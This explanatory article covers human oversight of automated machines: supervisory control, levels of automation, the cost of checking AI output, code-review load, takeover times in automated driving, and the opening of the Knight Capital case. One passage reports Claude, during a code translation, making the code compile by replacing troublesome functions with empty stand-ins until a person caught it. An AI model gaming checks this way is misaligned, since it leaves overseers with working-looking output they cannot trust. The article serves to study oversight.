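# Human oversight of automated machines and where it stops working

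## What people do when machines do most of the work

Human oversight of automated machines means watching a machine that runs by itself and interrupting, correcting or stopping it when something goes wrong. Engineers began studying it as a separate subject when computers took over the fine control of aircraft, spacecraft, power stations and undersea vehicles from human operators. It now also applies to warehouse robots and to software that writes other software. The machine does most of the sensing, computing and moving, while people decide what it should do, watch it as it runs, and judge whether its results are good enough.

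Both jobs appear in the working day of a "crew chief" at Plus One Robotics, which makes software for robot arms in warehouses. The arms move small items from plastic bins, called totes, into boxes. Software analyses a camera picture of each tote, and when its confidence falls below a set threshold, it sends the scene to a remote operator, who indicates the correct pick. Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy* describes this procedure, with the operator in Texas and the robots in warehouses around the world. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, an operator looks at a picture of an empty blue tote and clicks "Empty", and the arm moves on to the next one. The same operator claims to control 20 or more robots at once. The figure comes from the company's own blog and is plausible only because most picks never reach the operator's screen.

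The crew chief is *in the loop* for the blue tote, which means that the machine waits for a person's decision before it acts. A second monitor shows a live picture of an arm that is picking without help. If the crew chief can halt that arm from the desk, he or she is *on the loop*, which means that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Elsewhere, other arms are dropping items into boxes with nobody watching. People are *out of the loop* for those picks because no one can step in before the machine's action takes effect. One person can therefore hold all three positions in the same minute, each toward a different robot.

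An *overseer* monitors a running machine and can interrupt, correct or stop it. A *curator*, a term with no fixed technical meaning, sets the goal, selects among machine outputs and decides what to accept. Briana Brager, who works at an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, is mostly an overseer. She monitors the robots there and sends colleagues to wherever equipment has stopped or a package is stuck, according to *'Who Knows?'* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Workers using Amazon's planned new version of Proteus, a low floor robot that moves heavy carts, will be closer to curators. They will state a task in ordinary language and the software will work out priority, route and timing, according to *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Engadget). A worker who gives Proteus a task and then monitors the cart does both jobs. Amazon is still testing the system in its laboratories and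 plans to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

### Supervisory control

Engineers have long used the term *supervisory control* for this arrangement, in which a person instructs and monitors a computer that runs the machine. The classic treatment is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm with cameras and motors that a person controls from a distance.

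Divers were reaching the limits of depth, and going deeper took lives and was very expensive. A remotely controlled arm could go instead, but it was slower and less dexterous than a human hand. Cameras showed little in cloudy water, and delay and noise on the communication link distorted what the operator saw and felt. A fully autonomous robot would have needed no such link, but nobody knew how to build one. Sheridan and Verplank proposed giving a computer short stretches of the work under restricted conditions and keeping a person for planning and judgement. They expected that as computers improved, machines would take over some human functions but the demands on the others would grow, so the person's part would not steadily shrink.

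A manipulator that the MIT laboratory was developing at the time shows how the operator and the computer divide the work. To program the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator moves the mechanical hand onto the nut, presses a button to record the position, and sets a gripping force. The operator then records half a turn of the hand and adds a test in which the arm pulls on the nut. If the resistance exceeds a chosen limit, the nut is still on the thread, so the hand lets go, returns to the start and turns again. If the resistance is lower, the nut is free and the routine ends. The operator saves the sequence under a name, and from then on the computer runs it by itself, measuring the force and choosing the next motion. The operator can take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or freeze the arm with a stop button.

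Engineers use the term "closing a control loop" for measuring a result and correcting the next action. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control in the strict sense as control in which the computer closes such a loop, acting on new information with only a blanket authorization from the person. Its broader definition also includes a computer that condenses data for a display, or turns a brief command into detailed movements, without any feedback. Because the supervisor sees everything through the computer, the two can look identical from the control room, and the supervisor may not know whether the machine is correcting its own errors.

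Sheridan and Hennessy compared the supervisor to a manager of staff, who gives general directives and receives summaries. They wrote that a supervisor, like a manager, cannot be aware of every event in a complex system and may be unable to weigh everything relevant to a decision even with all the information at hand. Supervisors had this partial view even in the earliest systems, which were far slower and simpler than today's.

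Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into six functions. The earlier workshop report listed five and did not yet treat diagnosis as a separate step. The six functions can be split fairly cleanly between a curator and an overseer, though Sheridan did not split them this way.

| Function | What the person does | With the nut and bolt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides what the computer should do and when it should stop | Chooses which nuts must come off | Curator |
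| Programming | Turns the plan into instructions | Records positions, sets the force limit | Curator |
| Monitoring | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments | Follows the arm on the video screen | Overseer |
| Diagnosing | Works out what has gone wrong | Notices that the hand has slipped off the nut | Overseer |
| Intervening | Breaks into automatic control to stop it, redirect it or take over | Presses stop or pulls the stick | Overseer |
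| Learning | Uses experience to plan better | Raises the gripping force in the saved routine | Curator |

Learning could go in either row, since the overseer collects the experience and the curator uses it. A larger problem is that none of the six covers judging a finished product. Removing a nut leaves little to judge, because the nut is either off the bolt or still on it. A long report or a thousand lines of code is harder to judge, and checking such work has become a large part of what curators do.

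The functions also run at different speeds. In Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle, monitoring and adjusting alternate very quickly, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons reach the planning stage after a long delay. A person overseeing the machine therefore has to keep up with it, but can leave much of the curating until they are ready. When the machine gets faster, overseeing is usually the first function to fall behind.

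### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also described a scale of ten ways to share a decision between a person and a computer. Later authors usually reproduce it in condensed form. The right-hand column below adds the modern loop terms, which were not part of the original scale.

| Level | What the computer does | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
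| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
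| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Determines everything and acts regardless of the person | Out of the loop |

Level 5 is now familiar to anyone who uses an *AI agent*, an AI system that works toward a given goal by taking many steps with tools, such as running commands or editing files. Many agents show an *approval prompt*, a request for the user to allow or refuse one proposed action.

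The last four rows describe a person's role in a single step, not necessarily in a whole task. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that Sheridan and Verplank's title for the table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers stretched it to whole activities. A person who learns of a step only after the machine has taken it is out of the loop for that step. If the person can still stop the run before the next step, they are on the loop for the task as a whole. Whether this is good enough depends on whether a single step can do lasting damage. A claim that a person is "on the loop" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which action that person could still prevent.

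Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by splitting a machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the warehouse, the camera gathers information and the arm moves without human help. Analysis is automatic until confidence drops below the threshold, when the decision passes to the crew chief. Four levels, one for each function, describe this arrangement better than a single level would. The paper presents the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and warns that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work.

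Johnson and colleagues thought this repair too small. They argued that any scale of levels measures how independent the machine is but leaves out how much the person and the machine depend on each other. In their example, a computer that only gathers options for a person to choose from seems to rank below one that makes the choice. But if the computer filters the options, and the person has no other way of learning what they are, the filtering does much to determine the choice. Similarly, a machine that performs every part of a task but only on command is fully autonomous in the sense that it needs no help, but not at all in the sense of directing itself.

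Johnson and colleagues propose listing what the person and the computer need from each other, instead of assigning a level of automation. To approve an action well, a person needs the reasons for it and some measure of the computer's confidence. The computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do. A designer can build from such a list, whereas "level 5" specifies only that there will be a request and an answer. Johnson and colleagues were promoting their own design method, and the scale is still a useful shorthand for who acts first. But Sheridan himself, whom they quote, was surprised at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

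### Three histories of "human in the loop"

Different fields arrived at the phrase "human in the loop" separately. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace three lineages in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human is there to authorize consequential actions. Bonnie Docherty's 2012 report for Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a person must start the action, may abort it, or has no part in it. In machine learning, the phrase mostly concerns how people build a model. They label examples and correct outputs so that the next version performs better, whether or not this protects anyone.

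These are different promises, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that all three now fall on the user of an AI agent, who must catch the agent's mistakes and approve its actions, and whose responses may be used for further training. The crew chief is in much the same position, since a click on the screen authorizes the next movement, prevents a bad pick and becomes data. Robotics 24/7's *how supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* explains that Plus One tags the interventions and trains its next model on them, after which the robots send fewer requests and each crew chief covers more machines. A person in the loop in the machine-learning sense can therefore do the job well by reducing how often people have to step in, though for oversight in the aviation sense, the same trend leaves one person with more machines and less practice on each.

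A company that advertises a human in the loop may mean that a person guards against the machine's errors, signs off on its decisions, or supplies training data. According to Mitchell and colleagues, having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, even when that person is meant to be a safeguard.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs time, attention, understanding and authority to make a difference. Time is the interval between when trouble becomes visible and when it is too late to act. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines could act faster than people could correct them. Attention means watching the machine, even after hours in which nothing has happened. Understanding includes what psychologists call *situation awareness*, which is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. It also takes skill in the task,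 and Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation erodes that skill. Authority is the power to stop or change the machine, which requires a working control and an employer who lets the person use it. A surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another, so even an expert with full authority cannot oversee a machine if they have only half a second to respond.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reached a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drawing on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person is effective at it if and only if they meet four conditions. *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the risk. *Self-control*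 is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. *Fitting intentions* means the person wants to do the job properly. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Causal power corresponds closely to authority, and Sterz and colleagues exclude from it what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Epistemic access corresponds to understanding. Attention falls under self-control. Their example is a job watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. They count such oversight as ineffective without blaming the person. In practice, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 work-design study, keeping an overseer's attention depends partly on giving the person a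 stimulating task and some autonomy.

Their scheme treats time pressure as something that undermines the other conditions, rather than making time a condition of its own. For example, a few seconds' warning may be too short to understand a problem, and an override that is available for a split second may be impossible to press. This is logical, but counting time separately is useful in practice because time is the first condition to be lost when a machine gets faster, and training or a better-designed job can restore at most a little of it.

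The needs also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results describe participants' perceptions, not their actual knowledge, but they suggest that a person who cannot change the outcome may also come to feel less informed about it.

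None of the four needs corresponds to fitting intentions, because they describe what a job must provide, not what the person wants. This omission matters most when one person both curates and oversees. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must pick the best candidates from a hiring system's output and also guard against its unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates whom the system ranks lower. The user of an AI agent is in a similar position, wanting the task finished but having to judge at each prompt whether to delay it.

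## The curator's work of setting goals, choosing and checking

A curator states a goal, receives candidates from the machine, selects one, checks it, and then accepts it or sends it back. For example, a teacher asked an image generator for a picture about hand washing to show at school. The picture had no soap dispensers, so she rewrote the request and got a better picture. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes her case as part of a survey of 319 people who used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks, and their answers show how each step can go wrong.

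### What can go wrong at each step

A stated goal leaves out much of what the person takes for granted, and the machine fills the gaps. The teacher noticed the missing soap only because she could see the whole result at a glance. Gaps are harder to spot in longer work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to read about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and list the decisions in each. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division of labour is sensible as long as none of the "how" decisions matters to the user, who may never learn that the agent made them.

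The machine may offer many candidates that are too similar. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with generative AI produced a less varied set of results for the same task than people without it. Asking for ten versions therefore does not produce ten independent attempts, and it is hard to notice the absence of an option that the machine never offers. Choosing by comparison has a related weakness, because the best of five poor drafts looks good beside the other four. Some parts of a draft can also be wrong for the user even when others are right. One auditor who had ChatGPT summarize her career had to work out whether the regulations in the draft applied in her country.

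Of the 319 participants, 114 described checking the AI's output against outside sources. A nurse, for example, compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. But 58 described obstacles to inspecting the output, such as not knowing the subject, and 44 said they lacked the time. A sales representative with a daily quota said they used AI to save time and had little left to think about the result. These counts reflect what people chose to write about, so they are a poor guide to how common each problem is.

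Sending work back fails when the curator can see that something is wrong but cannot get it fixed, a problem 72 participants reported. One asked for a correction to some code and kept getting the same wrong solution. When several people share the job, a curator may also accept work that nobody has checked. A marketing worker left the checking of AI-written text to another part of the team, which is fine if that part of the team knows it is supposed to check.

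### When checking is cheaper than doing

Whether curating saves any work depends mostly on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand, the machine's draft is right with probability *p*, and checking a draft takes *c* minutes. The worker redoes each rejected draft by hand. If the worker catches every bad draft, the expected time per task is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

If a task takes 60 minutes by hand (*T*), the machine's drafts are right 80% of the time (*p*) and checking a draft takes 15 minutes (*c*), a worker who redoes the wrong drafts by hand spends an average of 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes per task, less than half the time of doing it all by hand. Curating saves time only while *c* is smaller than *p* × *T*, which here is 48 minutes. If checking took 50 minutes, working without the machine would be faster. Time spent stating the goal counts too, so a ten-minute brief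 raises the average from 27 minutes to 37.

Checkers miss some errors. If a machine gets 20 out of 100 tasks wrong and the checker catches only 70% of the bad drafts, the checker stops 14 and 6 go through.

| Way of working | Expected minutes per task | Wrong results per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, assuming no errors | 60 | 0 |
| 15-minute check that catches every bad draft | 27 | 0 |
| 50-minute check that catches every bad draft | 62 | 0 |
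| 15-minute check that catches 70% of bad drafts | 23.4 | 6 |
| No check | 0 | 20 |

The checker who misses 30% of bad drafts appears to save time compared with the one who misses none, because each missed draft saves the hour it would have taken to redo. But missing a draft saves time overall only if the mistake takes less than an hour to put right later, which may be true of a social media caption but is unlikely to be true of the nurse's leaflet.

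Failures on a hard task tend to repeat, as the participant with the stubborn code found, so a worker who sends drafts back to the machine may spend time checking two or three more and still have the task to do. If every new draft had a fresh 80% chance of being right, sending drafts back would be faster than redoing them by hand. The worker would check 1.25 drafts on average and finish in under 19 minutes.

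*The Verification Shift* (2026), a short opinion piece from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, points out that checking takes the time of experienced staff, so firms are tempted to hand it to juniors or reduce it to a click. It adds that a reviewer whom the firm rewards for speed will tend to approve work with little scrutiny, because, as the table shows, doing so makes the numbers look good.

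### From doing the task to looking after it

Lee and colleagues describe their participants' work as shifting from carrying out tasks to "task stewardship". People now verify information instead of gathering it, and fit the machine's solution into their own work instead of solving the problem themselves. Most felt that thinking took less effort with AI, though the share was lower for evaluating results (55% of tasks) than for understanding and summarizing material (79%).

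Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 tasks. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. More confidence in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the output, was associated with higher odds. These are correlations in self-reported data, and it might be reasonable to think less about output that is usually right. But people's confidence may not match how reliable the machine is on a particular task.

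*Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that professional and technical workers increasingly oversee and analyse a process they used to carry out themselves. The study compares this work with older supervisory control jobs, which vary widely in quality. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have interesting, well-paid work, while those who mind automated factory equipment often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs. Jobs using generative AI vary similarly, from tedious reviewing to skilled troubleshooting. The companies used the technology in quite different ways, so how tedious the work is depends at least partly on managers' choices.

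People who make content for social media have even fewer colleagues to share the checking with. Stief, Kirchner-Krath and Morschheuser (2026), in *How is Generative AI Transforming Content Creation on Social Media?*, interviewed 26 creators who had used generative AI. Their role had moved from making images and text towards controlling what the software made. Some valued this greatly, including one who could not "draw a decent stick figure" but could now produce pictures. Nearly all had to edit the output, and many needed several rounds of requests to get something usable, even when they only wanted ideas. Factual posts needed a new verification step. Creators also had to learn to describe what they wanted to see, a skill that someone who draws by hand hardly needs.

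### The review queue

Software developers leave better records of checking than almost anyone else. They submit work as *pull requests*, bundles of changes that a colleague is supposed to review before someone merges them into the shared code. When AI makes pull requests faster to write, the time needed to review each one does not fall.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

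Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 authored pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI does not account for the whole increase. When He and colleagues allowed for whatever affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. The company put no limit on AI spending, and the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

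Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to software.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

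The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. Almost all of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled. A reviewer may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but the record doesn't show whether they did. If the 89% applies to the same baseline as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

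This did not produce an obvious increase in bad code. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and in the one or two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The changes the company labelled as AI-written may also have been the safer ones.

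Reviewing AI-written work also seems to take longer. At this company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author, although they did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

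Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, is also mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from people with little stake in the code went through faster than those from core members, whereas the opposite was true of purely human work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations involved in AI. Roughly 80% of pull requests without traces of AI were reviewed, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people, rather than AI users in general, were skipping review.

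Reviewing is only one of the stages that hold up the extra output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from one year earlier, before the tools were so common, and compared how their activity changed. With the full set of tools, including agents that work unattended, *commits* (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases (finished versions for people to use) by 30%.

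Demirer and colleagues say the shrinkage occurs because machine output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as it becomes easier to replace one with the other. They estimate it at 0.25. If machine-written code and human effort carry equal weight in producing software, then at that elasticity an unlimited supply of code raises final output by only 26% unless people also do more.

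The pattern fits a human bottleneck, but it could also arise because some of the extra code was not worth releasing. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. They could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or whether users had not yet found them.

### One engineer and about fifty workflows

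A programmer needs to review very little of a machine's output by hand if there are other ways to check it. A clear recent example is Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. It was originally written in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a detailed account, but Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in making the project look successful.

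Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. Each workflow was a loop in which one copy of Claude did a piece of work, at least two others looked for faults in it, and one applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each. The final change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute, without sleeping, to read all of it in those 11 days.

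He didn't need to read most of the new code because the old program already defined what counted as correct. Each piece of Rust had a piece of Zig to match. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the new version, and they made over a million checks. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which became a list for the machines to fix. The copies of Claude that reviewed the code saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume that it was wrong.

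Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for it with Claude, and he tried the procedure on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. Later he compared samples of the old and new code, checked whether the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and made sure the tests weren't being skipped. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions for the loop instead of fixing the code. At one point Claude pursued the goal of getting everything to compile by replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. This was a goal-setting failure of the kind described earlier, and a person caught it by reading the output.

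All of the million tests passed before he merged the new version, but tests can only catch faults in what they exercise. The team later fixed 19 known faults. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In Zig, an instruction inside a certain kind of check always runs, but the Rust compiler removes both the check and the instruction from the version that goes to users. Developers' own test builds therefore worked, while the released version broke a feature that refreshes web pages during development in some projects.

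The software is in use. Willison (2026), an outside developer, searched the installed Claude Code program and found the names of 563 files, beginning with Rust files from Bun. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, and puts the cost of the AI at around $165,000. The time estimate is his own, and most projects don't have an existing program and a large set of tests to check the result against.

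### Work that a machine can verify

Formal mathematics checks work more thoroughly than Bun's tests do. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same check however long the proof is and whether a person or a machine wrote it. In terms of the earlier calculation, the human effort of checking the steps and the share of invalid proofs that get through are both close to zero. The person still has to set the goal. If the formal statement defines a term wrongly, the kernel will accept a valid proof of it, even though it isn't the theorem the person meant to prove.

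There is no mechanical checker for work that depends on judgement. Lee and colleagues report a concert director who found ChatGPT's suggested programmes too American for the setting, and a researcher who had to take words like "groundbreaking" out of an abstract. Each could see the fault at once only because they knew the audience. The Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation accepts that AI can sometimes check AI where correctness has a precise definition, but says that strategy, policy and software design lack one, so people must remain responsible for them.

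A single project can include both work that can be checked and decisions that need judgement. Tests could largely settle whether the Rust version of Bun behaved like the Zig version, but Sumner had to judge for himself whether Bun should move to Rust at all. An organization that wants to curate more with the same people can look for parts of the work that it can make checkable by writing tests or stating requirements exactly. This preparation will take up some of the time saved. If nobody on the staff can judge the output even with plenty of time, the organization has a different and harder problem.

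### Whether the person still improves the result

A curator who picks and rejects a machine's answers could in principle make the results worse. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person working alone gets 80. If the person replaces the machine's answer in 20 cases chosen at random, the pair gets 88 right, fewer than the machine alone. To do better than the machine, the person must choose 20 cases in which it made more than four errors, while a random choice would include about two. The person therefore needs to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, which is a different skill from being good at the task.

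*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. The combination did better than either partner when the person alone was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before coding agents, and most gave the person a single suggestion to accept or reject, which is a narrow version of curating.

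Chess shows how a person's contribution can shrink as machines improve. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method of working with several programs at once. For some years people cited the result as proof that a person and a machine together would beat either alone. Then the programs improved until a human who overruled them was more likely to spoil a move than to improve it. Chess has a fixed goal and a clear result, so once the machine chose better moves, the person had little else to do.

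The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from programming, where the goal is rarely so fixed. In a randomized trial, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI than without it on projects they already knew well. The trial used tools from early 2025, and results may well differ with newer ones. A year later, He and colleagues found large gains, but only small and statistically uncertain ones in the company's older code.

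The most direct recent evidence that the person directing the machine affects the result comes from Anthropic's data on Claude Code sessions. Users who seemed to be novices at the task achieved success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users who seemed at least moderately skilled. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than knowledge of programming, and a working grasp of the subject brought most of the benefit.

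But an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that is going well may make its user look more expert. Anthropic's analysis also compares better curators with worse ones, and covers only sessions with a person taking part. Finding out what a curator adds would require giving the agent the same requests and letting it work alone.

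## When machines act faster than people can respond

A machine with a working stop button can still be impossible to stop in time if people find out too late that it needs stopping. Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He used learning machines that played checkers as a counterexample to the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these machines could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person had not foreseen.

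Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to work out everything such a machine does, but he objected that this takes time. If a machine finishes its task in an hour and the analysis takes a week, even correct criticism may come too late to change anything. He concluded that to avoid disaster, people's understanding of their machines should develop at the same pace as the machines' performance.

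Wiener then explained why a means of stopping the machine is not enough. People need feedback to use the strength they have. A patient with the disease locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but cannot stand up, because the body does not sense its own position. An operator is in a similar condition when a machine acts on data faster than the operator can follow. Slower machines can cause the same problem if feedback arrives late enough. In his other example, the owner of a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible goes bankrupt because he learns that the bottles are unsaleable six months after he should have stopped making them.

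Wiener's demand for equal pace is stronger than his argument needs. An operator who sees smoke coming from a motor can switch it off without knowing the cause. The operator only needs to recognize that something is wrong and know that stopping is safe, which may take far less understanding than the machine's designers have. This does not help when stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car in the fast lane, or when a harmful action looks normal from outside. If people cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, Wiener advised them to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one they really want.

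### The deadline for stepping in

Wiener gave no formula, but his argument amounts to a condition. A person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Both sides start when the first sign of trouble appears, and the time to act includes any delay before the machine responds.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer database in one second. A person watching the agent's log might need 5 seconds to notice the command, 20 to work out which database it affects and 5 to stop the agent. They would be 29 seconds too late, and someone twice as quick would still be 14 seconds too late. Extending the time available helps much more than speeding up the person. If the company keeps a copy for 30 days where the agent cannot delete it, the person has 30 days to notice the deletion and restore the data. An approval prompt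 removes the time limit because the deletion doesn't begin until the person answers, though approval fatigue may lead them to answer without reading.

The time a person has to respond is harder to extend in a car. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 31 metres every second. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane 200 metres ahead and the car needs 70 metres to brake to a halt, the driver has 130 metres, or just over four seconds, to notice the lorry, understand that it is stationary and press the brake. A driver who is already watching the road can usually manage this. A driver who has been reading while the car drove itself might take six seconds, by which time the lorry is only 12 metres away.

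### Taking back the wheel

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied how long drivers took to resume control from automation. According to Claims Journal (2017), 26 people drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without a distracting task, and were asked to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed would travel about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers responded more slowly when they had the distracting task, and their times varied more.

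One driver took 25.7 seconds but may have needed much less time, since nothing in the simulated traffic forced these drivers to hurry. The spread still matters for design. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommends that designers look at the range of times as well as the average. A warning that is just long enough for the average driver will be too short for many others.

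Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only on a display, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. The effect of practice is a reason to be cautious about all such experiments, because a driver who took over five minutes ago is better prepared than one who last did so months ago.

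Studies of how quickly drivers take over from an automated car usually measure the time until the driver touches the controls, which doesn't show that the driver has understood the scene. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning. The drivers with less warning decided sooner but generally drove worse.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding more directly in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge each car's speed. Accuracy about the number and position of the cars stopped improving at clips of about 7 to 12 seconds, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver can brake for a lorry without all this information, but to swerve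 around it, the driver needs to know what is in the next lane and how fast it is approaching, which may take several seconds longer than getting both hands on the wheel.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In share trading, the harm builds up with each trade, so there is no single moment after which it is too late to intervene. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, acquired billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million on them. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

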